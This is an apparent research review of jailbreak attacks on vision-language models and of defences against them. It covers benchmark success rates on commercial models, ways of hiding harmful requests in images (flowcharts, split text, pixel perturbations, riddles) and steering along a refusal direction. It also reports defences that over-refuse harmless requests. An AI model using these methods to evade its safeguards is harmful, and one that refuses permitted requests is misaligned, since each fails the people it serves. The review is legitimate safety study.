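PHANTOM is a public collection of 47,524 jailbreak attempts, each with an image and a written prompt. Gallivanone and colleagues tested 1,100 attempts of each type on six commercial models.

Only the BAP type uses perturbed images. The researchers optimised these images with white-box access to open VLMs, using replies that agree to a request as the target text. A second language model then reworded the harmful request to make it look harmless, in up to five attempts.

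The other types of attack don't optimise pixels. IDEATOR generates new pictures related to the request and refines them over a conversation. MML, FC Attack and CS-DJ put the request into the image as text. MML disguises the text, FC Attack arranges it as a flowchart, and CS-DJ splits it into pieces placed among unrelated photos.

| Model | Perturbed photo (BAP) | Generated picture (IDEATOR) | Disguised text (MML) | Flowchart (FC Attack) | Text among photos (CS-DJ) |
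|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 30% | 76% | 61% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 38% | 85% | 71% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 9% | 56% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 33% | 3% | 63% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 26% | 15% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 53% | 43% | 37% | 66% |

BAP averages a 32% success rate across the six models, and CS-DJ averages 77%. Most of PHANTOM's high success rates therefore come from attacks that put text in images, and they don't show how well perturbations work.

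Even the BAP rates don't show how much the perturbation contributed, because the reworded request is itself a text jailbreak. The results lack a comparison using the same text with an unaltered photo, like the one Bailey and colleagues included in their white-box test. The rewording could therefore account for all of BAP's success on commercial models. This is the likelier explanation, since Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images for a similar goal and found almost no transfer.

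Gallivanone and colleagues present their results as clear evidence that attacks transfer from open models to closed ones. Transfer isn't surprising for the three attack types that use text in images, because they don't need a perturbation that also works on another encoder.

They used a public harm classifier to judge the replies, and they caution that it can be wrong about partly harmful or evasive ones. They also used it as the judge when generating the BAP attacks, which could favour prompts whose replies it wrongly flags, as well as prompts that really work. They didn't check the replies by hand.

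Empty replies also counted as failed attacks. Claude returned them most often and GPT least often, probably because of content filters around the models. The success rates therefore apply to the whole service, including any filter that blocks the input or the reply.

A jailbreak rate for one version of a model is a poor guide to the rate for the next. BAP's success rate rose from 8% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 44% on Opus 4.7, while MML's fell from 56% to 3%. With 1,100 attempts per cell, sampling error can't explain changes this large. The cause could be a change in the model, in the filters, or in how the classifier responds to a new style of answer. Gallivanone and colleagues note that recent models often give long replies that mix some harmful content with harmless material.

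### Perturbed images of text

Cisco's experiment combines a rendered-text attack with an embedding-space attack. The image contains a harmful request in words that are hard to read because they are small, blurred or turned sideways. The attacker then perturbs the pixels to bring the image's embedding closer to the embedding of the same request as text.

*Reading Between the Pixels*, the first part of the project, compared typed requests with images of the same text, using 1,000 prompts. Typed requests succeeded more often than images on both GPT-4o (36% against 8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47% against 22%). Success fell as the distance between the embeddings of the image and the text grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across four models.

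This correlation could simply reflect legibility, because blur increases the distance and also makes the words harder to read. In the second part, Cisco therefore reduced the distance directly. The researchers chose 50 prompts that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed on both as degraded images. Using four open embedding models as surrogates, they perturbed the images by up to 12.5% (about 32 steps out of 255), twice the budget in the main O-Attack tests.

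The perturbation helped GPT-4o read very small text. Replies that failed because the model couldn't read the words fell from 35 to 10. But once GPT-4o could read the requests, it mostly refused them. Refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one request succeeded.

With sideways text, GPT-4o refused 28 of the 50 requests before the perturbation, and 8 of the 50 succeeded after it. Cisco presents this as a sign that perturbations can also weaken refusals, but the GPT-4o results give that little support. Reading failures fell from 12 to 7, which could account for five of the eight successes, while refusals and miscellaneous failures together fell only from 38 to 35.

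The evidence is stronger for Claude. Its refusals of sideways text fell from 27 to 19, its empty replies fell from 13 to 8, and 11 requests succeeded.

Claude's largest increase was on heavily blurred text, where 14 of the 50 requests succeeded and empty replies fell from 39 to 14. Cisco takes an empty reply to mean that Claude couldn't process the image, while Gallivanone and colleagues treat empty replies as refusals, probably by a filter. The empty replies alone don't show which explanation is correct. If these were also refusals by a filter, the perturbation got blurred requests past it, which would be a more serious weakness than the one Cisco describes.

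The samples are small, so 14 successes out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 42%. The selection also favours the attack, because models don't always give the same reply twice and some requests that failed once would succeed on a second try without any perturbation. A second run of the unperturbed images would show how many, but Cisco doesn't report one.

Cisco also says such images could get past filters that transcribe text, because people and transcription tools would struggle to read the blurred or tiny words. It doesn't report running a transcription tool on them. The claim is doubtful for sideways text, which a filter could read after rotating the image.

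SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* (2026) describes a more alarming use, a web page banner with a hidden order to steal a user's data. Cisco's rates measure compliance with harmful requests, not how often an AI agent would carry out such an order.

### What a model sees and what it will say

O-Attack makes commercial models describe a chosen scene about three-quarters of the time, yet Schaeffer and colleagues, and later Gupta and colleagues, found that jailbreak images rarely transfer even between small open models. The attacks had different goals. A jailbreak image has to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An image that makes a model describe geese only has to change what the model recognises in the image, because the model then describes its input as usual and has no reason to refuse.

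A jailbreak image of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues tested has to make a model answer a request that it already interprets correctly but would normally refuse. No ordinary picture means "comply with harmful requests", so the attacker has no shared visual meaning to match. The attacker has to search for an image that has this effect on a particular language model, and another model may not respond in the same way.

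The effect of adding surrogates supports this explanation. O-Attack transferred much better with three encoders than with one. Even eight surrogates didn't help the jailbreak images from Schaeffer and colleagues transfer unless the surrogates were near-copies of the target. If both kinds of attack relied on features that models share, extra surrogates should have helped both.

O-Attack also succeeded 71% to 96% of the time on seven small open models, including 96% on a version of LLaVA, so attacks can transfer to small models when the aim is to produce a chosen description. Greater similarity between the internal representations of large models therefore can't fully explain the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues put no limit on the size of their changes, so faint changes don't explain their failure either.

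The two studies differ in their surrogates as well as their aims. Nie and colleagues optimised against encoders alone, and Schaeffer and colleagues against whole VLMs. A cleaner test would use the same surrogates and targets for both aims.

The compositional attack involves both aims, because the model has to interpret the image as showing the chosen subject and then answer rather than refuse. It succeeded 87.0% of the time on LLaVA, a model with weak refusals whose encoder the attacker knew exactly. O-Attack's results suggest that an attacker could now make a commercial model misread an image as a chosen subject without knowing its encoder, but the model could still refuse to answer.

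None of these four studies tested that combination on a commercial model. The closest is IDEATOR, which succeeded 9% to 53% of the time using pictures openly related to the harmful request. But IDEATOR also rewords the request over several turns, so its success rates are weak evidence of how a model would answer a short, innocent question about a disguised image.

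## Studies of internal states: why refusals learned from text miss some images

Whether a model refuses a request carried by an image depends on how well the refusals it learned from text transfer to image vectors. Researchers have studied this transfer by examining the hidden vectors of open models, retraining those models, and changing the form of requests.

### Two regions for one meaning

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, so a photo of a sauce bottle and the words "a bottle of sauce" have clearly different embeddings. They named this the modality gap, and it is one likely reason why text targets failed in *Jailbreak in Pieces*. Models trained like CLIP still often have a pronounced gap, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*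 (2026).

CLIP's training objective helps to explain why the gap persists. For each image in a batch, training minimises

loss = −log [ exp(s/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where s is the image's similarity to its own caption, the sⱼ are its similarities to all the captions in the batch, and τ is a temperature that sets how much small differences count. Suppose that a photo has a similarity of 0.31 to its own caption and 0.15 to each of 999 others, and that τ is 0.01. The objective then gives the right caption a probability of 99.99%. Moving the photo all the way to its caption would hardly lower the loss, so training has little reason to do it.

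Liang and colleagues trace the gap to random starting weights, which confine each encoder's output to its own narrow cone, and to training, which keeps the cones apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap more to training, because a gap remained in a simulation that removed the other suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including flawed training data and too little training. It also cites two studies that tried to narrow the gap after training and found that doing so can make a model perform worse.

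Refusals depend on how the language model's own hidden vectors change when a picture comes with the request. The gap between CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder doesn't by itself explain a jailbreak, because LLaVA doesn't use the text encoder.

Suppose refusal training has taught the restaurant's assistant to refuse whenever a certain hidden number exceeds 2. A typed request for the sauce recipe produces a 3, so the assistant refuses. If the customer attaches a picture that lowers the number to 1.5, the assistant answers. Real models may work similarly. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and others that refusal in text-only models depends on a nearly one-dimensional feature.

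Researchers disagree about what an adversarial image does to the model. It might keep the model from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or the model might detect the harm and answer anyway. A related idea is that the model interprets the input well enough, but the input is unlike anything in its refusal training.

### Does the model still recognise a harmful request?

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) argue that images make harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart. They tested three LLaVA models on VLGuard, a dataset that pairs each safe image with one harmful and one harmless instruction. For each input, they averaged the last-layer vectors and plotted the result in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless instructions formed separate clusters without images, both in the VLMs and in the language models inside them, but the clusters overlapped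 when images were included.

The text-only result suggests that turning a language model into a VLM doesn't erase what it learned about harmful text. The overlap for inputs with images is much weaker evidence, because those averages covered the image positions as well as the words. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 image vectors and a 20-word question, about 97% of the average comes from the picture. LLaVA also normally puts the picture before the question, and its language model computes each position only from earlier ones, so the image positions are identical whichever question follows. The two averages would therefore nearly coincide even if the model distinguished the questions perfectly.

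In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied only the internal state vectors at the last position, where the model has processed the whole input. They gave LLaVA-1.5 and two other open VLMs harmless and openly harmful requests, all with images, and divided the harmful requests into those the model refused and those that jailbroke it. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, one axis separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and the other separated refused requests from jailbroken ones. A simple classifier trained on the full vectors told all three groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and late layers.

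Many of the jailbroken replies also contained warnings about danger or illegality. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harmful intent but fails to refuse.

They criticise Guo and colleagues for relying on requests whose harmful meaning appears only in the image, so that the wording changes along with the picture. That criticism doesn't apply to the clustering experiment, which paired openly harmful instructions with safe images. The averaging more likely explains the disagreement.

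If a classifier can separate harmful from harmless inputs using the model's internal vectors, the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two, but the model may not use it. The classifier might also rely on differences in topic or wording. Refused and jailbroken requests are partly bound to separate at the last position, because the model chooses its first word there, and "Sorry" and "Sure" require different vectors. The groups already separate in the middle layers, which is more informative but still a correlation.

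### Changing the hidden state

Wei and colleagues went on to change the vectors directly. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of 50 refused requests and of 50 jailbroken ones, and took the direction from the refused average to the jailbroken one. Write d for this direction, scaled to length 1. The amount by which a picture pushes a request towards jailbreak is

s = (h with the picture − h without it) · d

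where h is the vector at the last position. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 2) for refused requests and (4, 6) for jailbroken ones. Then d is (0.6, 0.8). If a picture moves a request from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the change is (2, 1) and s is 2. Subtracting 2d gives (1.8, 0.4). This is exactly as far along d as the request was without the picture, but it keeps the rest of the picture's effect.

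As a share of the total change, s was typically above 0.3 for jailbroken requests and below 0.1 for harmless ones. Adding even a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate by 28% on HADES, a collection of harmful requests with images. Meaningful pictures have a larger effect. Both s and the success rate rose when the researchers covered harmful pictures with less noise, and when pictures matched the text more closely.

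The strongest evidence comes from interventions on LLaVA-1.5. Shifting the model's internal states along d turned 67.7% to 80.1% of refused requests into jailbreaks. Removing the shift along d from jailbroken requests lowered the attack success rate, and removing more of it lowered the rate further. Removal cut the rate from 84.9% to 12.4% for HADES images that combined an illustration and a written keyword, and from 76.1% to 11.3% for the only attack in the paper that optimises pixels.

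This is causal evidence, since changing the state changes the behaviour in both directions. It is weaker evidence about where the failure starts. Wei and colleagues defined d by comparing refusals with answers, so a push along d might work by controlling how the reply begins, even if the original image succeeded for a different reason. A random push of the same length would be a useful comparison, because a large enough push in many other directions might also stop the model from refusing. The experiment also doesn't explain why a picture would push the model along d.

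The explanation also works less well when only the picture carries the harmful subject, as in the compositional attack. On LLaVA-1.5, removing the push only lowered the attack success rate for such requests in HADES from 67.0% to 35.3%. On the other two models, the rate fell from about 67% to 9.2% and 3.6%, so the weakness may be specific to LLaVA. Wei and colleagues point out that pictures convey abstract harms such as fraud poorly, so the model may fail to recognise what the attacker wants in some of these requests.

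### Unusual images that the model can still read

Developers train VLMs on enormous numbers of images but teach them to refuse with far fewer examples. A VLM might therefore still understand a harmful image that has been altered, but fail to refuse the request. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* using inputs slightly out of distribution (OOD), meaning somewhat unlike the training data. They found that mild distortion of a harmful image usually made an attack more successful, while heavy distortion made it less so.

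They express the success rate as a product:

success = I · (1 − r) · q

where I is the chance that enough of the harmful meaning survives the distortion, r is the chance that the model then refuses, and q is the chance that an answer it doesn't refuse is actually what the attacker wanted. For example, suppose q stays at 0.8. With no distortion, I might be 0.95 and r 0.9, which gives a success rate of 8%. If mild distortion lowers I to 0.9 and r to 0.5, success rises to 36%. If heavy distortion lowers them to 0.4 and 0.2, it falls back to 26%. The formula is true by definition, so the evidence has to come from measuring its parts.

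The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with shuffled images. They cut each image into blocks, shuffled the blocks, and asked each model to extract key phrases from the image alone, to label the image and question together as harmful or harmless, and to answer the question.

| Measure | Original image | Lightest shuffling | Heaviest shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: similarity of key phrases to the true meaning | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.215 |
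| GPT-4o-mini: labelled harmful | 38.8% | 37.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini: refused | 84.1% | 73.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5: similarity of key phrases to the true meaning | 0.189 | 0.239 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5: labelled harmful | 5.6% | 21.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5: refused | 97.7% | 91.1% | 85.2% |

Refusals on GPT-4o-mini clearly fell before the other two measures did. But the tests of understanding may partly measure refusals too. GPT-5 labelled only 6% of the original inputs harmful, yet refused 98% of them. It may have refused to give a label at all, which would count as a wrong answer. That would also explain why GPT-5 appeared to understand the images better after light shuffling, when it refused less.

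Zhou and colleagues showed the trade-off more clearly in another test, in which they gave Qwen2.5-VL harmful requests drawn in increasingly irregular lettering. Between the lowest of five levels of irregularity and the middle one, refusals fell from 59% to 36% and attack success rose from 42% to 57%. At the next level, refusals fell further, to 18%, but attack success dropped to 13%. Their score for how much of the meaning survived fell only from 0.253 to 0.231 at that step, so either the score is a poor measure of legibility or a small loss of meaning matters a great deal.

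If mild distortion works by weakening refusals, it shouldn't help attacks on a model that rarely refuses. The researchers tested this on four versions of LLaVA-1.5. A version with extra safety training resisted every attack that used the original images, but some succeeded after moderate shuffling. The standard versions already answered most of the harmful requests, and shuffling mostly made those attacks fail.

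Zhou and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with the difference between broad pretraining and narrow safety training being the cause, but they do not claim to have shown this. They add that the same pattern could arise if refusals depend on finer distinctions than general understanding does.

Their account might extend to perturbed images, which also give the language model unusual vectors. But the attacks they studied shuffle, combine or blend pictures rather than optimising pixels, and an optimised perturbation could instead push the model directly towards an answer. They also found that ordinary noise, compression and small shifts in position turned some of GPT-4.1's refusals into answers, which is another reason to want a random-noise comparison in the transfer tests by Guan and colleagues.

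### Harmful requests in clean pictures

Azulay and colleagues used undistorted pictures in tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The pictures conveyed a harmful request through symbols, through a harmless object or word in place of a harmful one, or through a riddle. The researchers compared each method with a text version. The table gives the success rate for text first, then for pictures. For every method except riddles, an attack counted as successful if any of five tries worked.

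| Model | Symbols | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% / 40.9% | 8.1% / 4.1% | 8.1% / 12.9% | 39.6% / 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% / 97.5% | 58.8% / 52.0% | 58.8% / 32.8% | 67.9% / 52.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 8.2% | 16.9% / 11.5% | 16.9% / 14.4% | 24.5% / 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% / 86.2% | 29.5% / 35.6% | 29.5% / 51.5% | 51.6% / 29.6% |
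| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% / 87.4% | 39.0% / 41.1% | 39.0% / 58.1% | 62.3% / 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% / 14.5% | 19.0% / 45.6% | 19.0% / 48.6% | – / 6.3% |

When one of these attacks works, the model has interpreted the image correctly and identified the attacker's request, but its refusal training didn't cover requests in that form. The attacks use no optimised perturbation, so the encoder flaws that pixel attacks exploit can't explain these results.

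Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to pictures, and highlight the fourfold difference for symbols on Claude Haiku 4.5. But pictures beat text in only 11 of the table's 23 comparisons, and riddles worked better as text on every model that had figures for both. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the disguise, whether in words or pictures.

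Refusals may be weaker for pictures even if picture and text attacks succeed equally often. Models misunderstood the picture riddles more often than the written ones, and a misunderstood request fails even if the model would otherwise have answered it. In the earlier formula, pictures may lower both I and r. Azulay and colleagues suspect that some of their attacks fail because models misunderstand the pictures, and that these attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting images.

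The researchers also examined Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states while it described pictures with a replaced object. They converted the hidden vectors from each layer into the words those vectors most favoured. Words for the dangerous object ranked highly in the middle layers, and the harmless object's name recovered only at the end. In a separate analysis, late-layer activity along the refusal direction was much weaker for these pictures than for openly harmful ones. This fits the idea that a model can register a harmful meaning without refusing, but both findings are correlations, and the researchers call them preliminary.

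A model's refusals can also cover some image tasks and miss others. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary questions about a picture with grounding tasks, where the model has to locate something in it. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of the questions but only 9.7% of the grounding tasks. After fine-tuning on harmful examples of both kinds, it refused 92.9% of the questions and 96.5% of the grounding tasks. Both tasks use images, so a gap between image and text vectors can't explain the difference before fine-tuning.

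### Why the problem looks easy to fix

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to refuse 500 harmful requests drawn as text in images, mixed with harmless examples. Training on FigStep images cut FigStep's success rate from 48% to 2%. Training on images with irregular lettering cut that attack's success rate from 60% to 4% and FigStep's to 8%. But shuffled pictures still succeeded 30% to 32% of the time. The refusals therefore carried over better to attacks that looked like the training images than to attacks that looked different.

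This training intervention shows that broader coverage can restore refusals, but it doesn't prove that narrow coverage caused the original failure. Training a model to refuse certain inputs could work regardless of why it answered them before.

Similar results led Guo and colleagues to describe a paradox in which VLMs are easy to attack but apparently also easy to defend. In earlier work, fine-tuning on VLGuard had cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 90% to zero. But when Guo and colleagues asked models fine-tuned this way only to describe safe images, the models often refused.

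The same problem affects newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites Rong and others, who found that VLGuard fine-tuning raised a Qwen3-VL model's refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 95%. Tests made up only of attacks miss this problem, because a defence that refuses nearly everything will score well on them.

Scoring also makes defences look better than they are. Guo and colleagues compared two common judges, one that searches replies for refusal phrases and one that uses Llama Guard, and found that the two agreed about as often as they would by chance. The researchers then told models to answer every question and add "I'm sorry" at the end. By the phrase-based measure, this reduced FigStep's success rate to almost zero, even though the instruction didn't tell the models to withhold anything.

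### Training on text alone

If refusals learned from text didn't reach images at all, more training on text wouldn't help. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, found that it helped a great deal. They retrained only the language model inside LLaVA, using only text, and left the encoder and projection unchanged. Their method, called textual unlearning, minimises

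total = −0.5 · (loss on harmful answers) + (loss on refusals) + (change in answers to ordinary questions)

The minus sign makes harmful answers less likely. The second term trains the model on replacement answers, and the last keeps its other answers close to the original model's.

The next table compares this with training on images and text together. It gives success rates, as judged by Llama Guard, for the images from *Jailbreak in Pieces* and for miniJailBreakV, a mixed collection of attacks.

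| Training | *Jailbreak in Pieces*, LLaVA-1.5 | miniJailBreakV, LLaVA-1.5 | *Jailbreak in Pieces*, LLaVA-1.6 | miniJailBreakV, LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | 54.9% | 40.7% |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning, varied image attacks | 7.9% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

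Training on text took about two hours, while the other methods took about 14. The comparison doesn't show that text is inherently better training data, because FigStep is small and contains only images of text. Fine-tuning on a varied set of image attacks worked nearly as well as text-only unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether the data include images.

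The success against *Jailbreak in Pieces* makes sense, because those images imitate the embeddings of ordinary pictures. In one printed example, the retrained model identified the hidden objects as drug equipment and declined to help. An image optimised to force a particular reply from the whole model needn't resemble any ordinary picture. Chakraborty and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, so their results don't show whether the method would work against new images optimised to attack the retrained models.

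Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the success of text-only training. They found that in existing tests, the typed question often reveals what is harmful about the picture, so a model can refuse without using the picture. For example, one *Jailbreak in Pieces* request asks how to get the objects shown onto a plane without being caught. According to *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), Hu's team found that safety learned from text-only fine-tuning often fails to generalise to images.

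Revealing questions probably account for only some of the improvement. The retrained LLaVA also refused a vague request to explain how to make the objects in a picture, although the request's text alone is harmless. But it may have learned to refuse vague requests more often whatever the picture shows. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed, but those questions don't test for this. A better test would pair the same vague request with harmful and harmless pictures and compare how often the model refuses each.

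## Tests of defences that turn the image back into text

A recovery defence converts an image into words so that a guard trained on text can judge them. Unlike training on text, which changes the model's own refusals, it leaves the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues built one for *Blind, Not Weak*. It catches most harmful requests written in an image, but they didn't test it on perturbed images.

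### From picture to verdict

Suppose a customer draws the words "house sauce recipe" in a picture and types "Please help with the request in the picture." The defence handles this in four steps:

1. The restaurant's own VLM transcribes any writing in the picture and adds one sentence about whatever else it shows.
2. The same VLM takes the typed words and the transcript together and restates the request in plain English, with instructions not to answer it. The result might be "Give me the recipe for the house sauce."
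3. A guard judges the restated request and blocks it if it seems harmful.
4. If the guard lets the request through, the VLM answers the original question about the original picture.

Write t for the typed words, v for the picture, M for the VLM and G for the guard. Then:

r = t followed by M's transcript of v

d = M's restatement of r

if G flags d, refuse; otherwise reply with M(t, v)

A stricter version also runs the guard on r and refuses if the guard flags either text. This second check helps when the restatement drops something that the transcript kept.

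The reply M(t, v) is what matters for perturbed images, because the VLM still answers from the pixels the attacker supplied and only the guard uses the recovered text.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on two open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, with five guards. Four of the guards take only text, and the fifth, GuardReasoner-VL, also takes the image. The researchers disguised each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, in eleven ways. Six put the request in an image, for example as a FigStep list, a flowchart, pale grey lettering or a grid that scatters parts of the request among harmless questions. The other five disguised the request in typed text, for example as set theory, classical Chinese or a code-completion task.

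### What the guard gains from a transcript

In the headline result, text-only guards went from blocking 0% of the harmful images to blocking 67–90%. WildGuard's results on Qwen2.5-VL varied by image type. Before recovery, it blocked none of the images in five of the six types. It blocked 52% of the sixth type, which left a key phrase in the typed question, and this accounts for its 9% average in one run. Recovering the text raised the rate to 67–87% for five types, but only to 29% for the grid.

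Averaged over all six image types, the four text-only guards blocked 62–74% of harmful images on Qwen2.5-VL and 81–94% on InternVL3. The guards probably did better on InternVL3 because it recovers the requests more accurately. When a separate language model compared the restatements with the original requests, InternVL3 had preserved the request for 83% of images and Qwen2.5-VL for 61%.

To find out which step was responsible, Zhang and colleagues gave WildGuard several versions of the same recovered text. They also measured how many of the original request's content words each version kept. The harmless images contained requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of borderline requests that models should answer.

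| What WildGuard received | Harmful images blocked | Harmless images blocked | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text only | 9% | 0% | – |
| Transcript | 92% | 69% | 80% |
| Transcript, reworded | 42% | 46% | 25% |
| Transcript, restated as a plain request | About 69% | About 48% | 40% |

The guards caught the most attacks when given the plain transcript, and fewer with either kind of rewriting. The gain therefore comes from giving the guard words it had never received, while restating the request mainly makes the guard less strict. GuardReasoner-VL, which already had the image, gained only 17 percentage points from the transcript, while the others gained 69 to 84.

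The guard also receives the words in harmless images, and how many more of those images it blocks as a result depends on the guard. On Qwen2.5-VL, the transcript made WildGuard block 84 percentage points more of the harmful images and 69 points more of the harmless ones. For Llama Guard 3, the increases were 70 and 9 points.

### The cost of covering every disguise

Attackers can try several disguises, so Zhang and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of the eleven disguises worked. If one disguise breaks 20 of the 100 requests and another breaks 20 different ones, each has a success rate of 20%, but an attacker who tries both breaks 40%. By this combined measure, the attacks broke 89% of requests on undefended Qwen2.5-VL, while the average disguise broke 27%.

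Each cell in the next table gives the combined ASR and then the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless but borderline requests that the guard blocked or the VLM refused. Without any defence, Qwen2.5-VL refused 26% of these requests.

| Guard on Qwen2.5-VL | Guard alone | With recovery | With recovery and re-screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% / 48% | 68% / 62% | 43% / 83% |
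| Qwen3Guard | 75% / 49% | 68% / 62% | 50% / 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% / 65% | 71% / 59% | 63% / 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% / 29% | 78% / 33% | 49% / 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% / 44% | 81% / 47% | 58% / 62% |

Five guards, two VLMs and three set-ups make 30 configurations, none of which combined an ASR of at most 40% with over-refusal under 70%. The over-refusal limit didn't affect this result, because the lowest ASR in any configuration was 43%. If both limits were 50%, one configuration (Llama Guard 3 with re-screening) would qualify, with an ASR of 49% and over-refusal of 36%. Each ASR also has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, because there were only 100 harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues say that the lack of a configuration within the original limits describes only the ones they tried and doesn't prove that a better one is impossible.

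For most guards, a lower ASR still comes with more over-refusal. Re-screening lowered the ASR and raised over-refusal in all ten pairings of guard and VLM. Rewording the instructions for transcription and restatement had a similar effect. In a test with nine of the disguises, one rewording lowered the ASR from 45% to 28% but raised over-refusal from 64% to 79%.

These totals understate how well recovery works on images, because much of the remaining ASR comes from typed disguises. With recovery, the average ASR of the code-completion attack rose from 36% to 52%. In one example, the VLM restated the attack as a request to write a function and left out the harmful words hidden in the code. For a set of four image attacks, the reduction in combined ASR was statistically significant in eight of the ten pairings, but for all eleven disguises together it was not significant in any.

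With WildGuard and re-screening, five of the image types together succeeded on 7% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL. Without a defence, all six types together had succeeded on 55%. Recovering the text from images therefore works against rendered text, though this defence also refused 84% of harmless requests.

An attacker who knows about the defence can regain some of the lost success. Zhang and colleagues built one that revised its requests until the restatement got past WildGuard. This raised its success rate from 7% to 38% against recovery, and to 25% with re-screening. The revisions also weakened the requests. With only recovery in use, the VLM answered 94% of them, but most of the answers weren't harmful.

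### Pictures with no words to recover

Zhang and colleagues exclude pixel-space and embedding-space attacks as "leaving no legible payload to invert". They present this as a limit of what the defence is built for, not as a test they had yet to run. They didn't run either kind of image through the defence, so the exclusion rests on an argument about how recovery works, not on a measured failure.

The argument is easiest to state for a perturbed picture v′ whose description is the same as the original picture's. Write R(v) for the text that the defence recovers from a picture v. The guard's verdict depends only on the typed words and this text, so if R(v′) = R(v), then

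G(t, R(v′)) = G(t, R(v))

for every possible guard. A guard that blocks the attack must also block the same question about the untouched picture. A better guard can't help, because both inputs have become the same text by the time it receives them. The VLM, meanwhile, answers from v′ itself and can respond very differently.

Many pictures must share the same description. By the earlier count, a 224-by-224 photo has about 10^228,579 versions at 16/255, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only about 10^225 texts of 50 tokens. If every description has 50 tokens, an average of at least 10^228,354 versions share each description.

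This counting doesn't prove that harmful versions share their descriptions with harmless ones, because a single extra word, such as "tampered", could separate them if the model writing the description could tell the difference. The defence also doesn't need to reconstruct the perturbation, because the guard only needs enough information to recognise a harmful request. Whether recovery can work therefore depends on what models write about these images.

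The table shows what to expect for three kinds of image. It separates descriptions by an unrelated captioning model from those by the protected VLM itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' defence.

| | Words drawn in the picture | Image optimised against the whole model | Image matched to another picture's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model's description | The words | The cover picture | Probably the cover picture |
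| Protected VLM's description | The words | The cover picture, or text forced by the perturbation | Probably the hidden subject |
| What a guard could block | The request | Mainly a harmful typed question | The question combined with the subject |
| Did Zhang and colleagues test it? | Yes | No | No |

Rendered text survives the conversion from image to text as long as the model can read it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that text too degraded for the VLM to transcribe will also be too degraded for it to follow. The same reasoning would apply to Cisco's perturbed images of blurred text. A perturbation that helps a VLM read the request should also help that VLM transcribe it, even where a separate transcription tool fails.

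An image optimised against the whole model is harder to deal with. Such images rarely work on other models, so an unrelated captioning model would probably just describe the cover picture. The caption would then add nothing to the typed words that a text guard already checks. The guard could block the requests typed in the jailbreaks by Qi and colleagues, but not the ordinary questions in the fixed-sentence attack by Bailey and colleagues. The VLM would answer those questions with the perturbation still in the image.

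If the protected VLM writes the description, the perturbation can affect the description too. The image from Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA give the same reply to almost any request, so a request to transcribe the picture might also produce that reply, and the guard would receive a friendly sentence with a link in it. Qi and colleagues optimised their panda image to produce insults, some of which might appear in the transcript and alert the guard. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to optimise the image for both a harmless transcript and a harmful reply.

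In an embedding-space attack, the image carries a subject that the protected VLM can recognise. A captioning model with a different encoder would probably describe the fruit in the customer's altered photo, but the restaurant's VLM works from vectors that the attacker matched to the sauce bottle. When the recovery step prompts the VLM for a sentence about the picture, the VLM may well write "a bottle of the house sauce". Rewriting "How do I make this?" with that description gives "How do I make the house sauce?", which a guard can judge.

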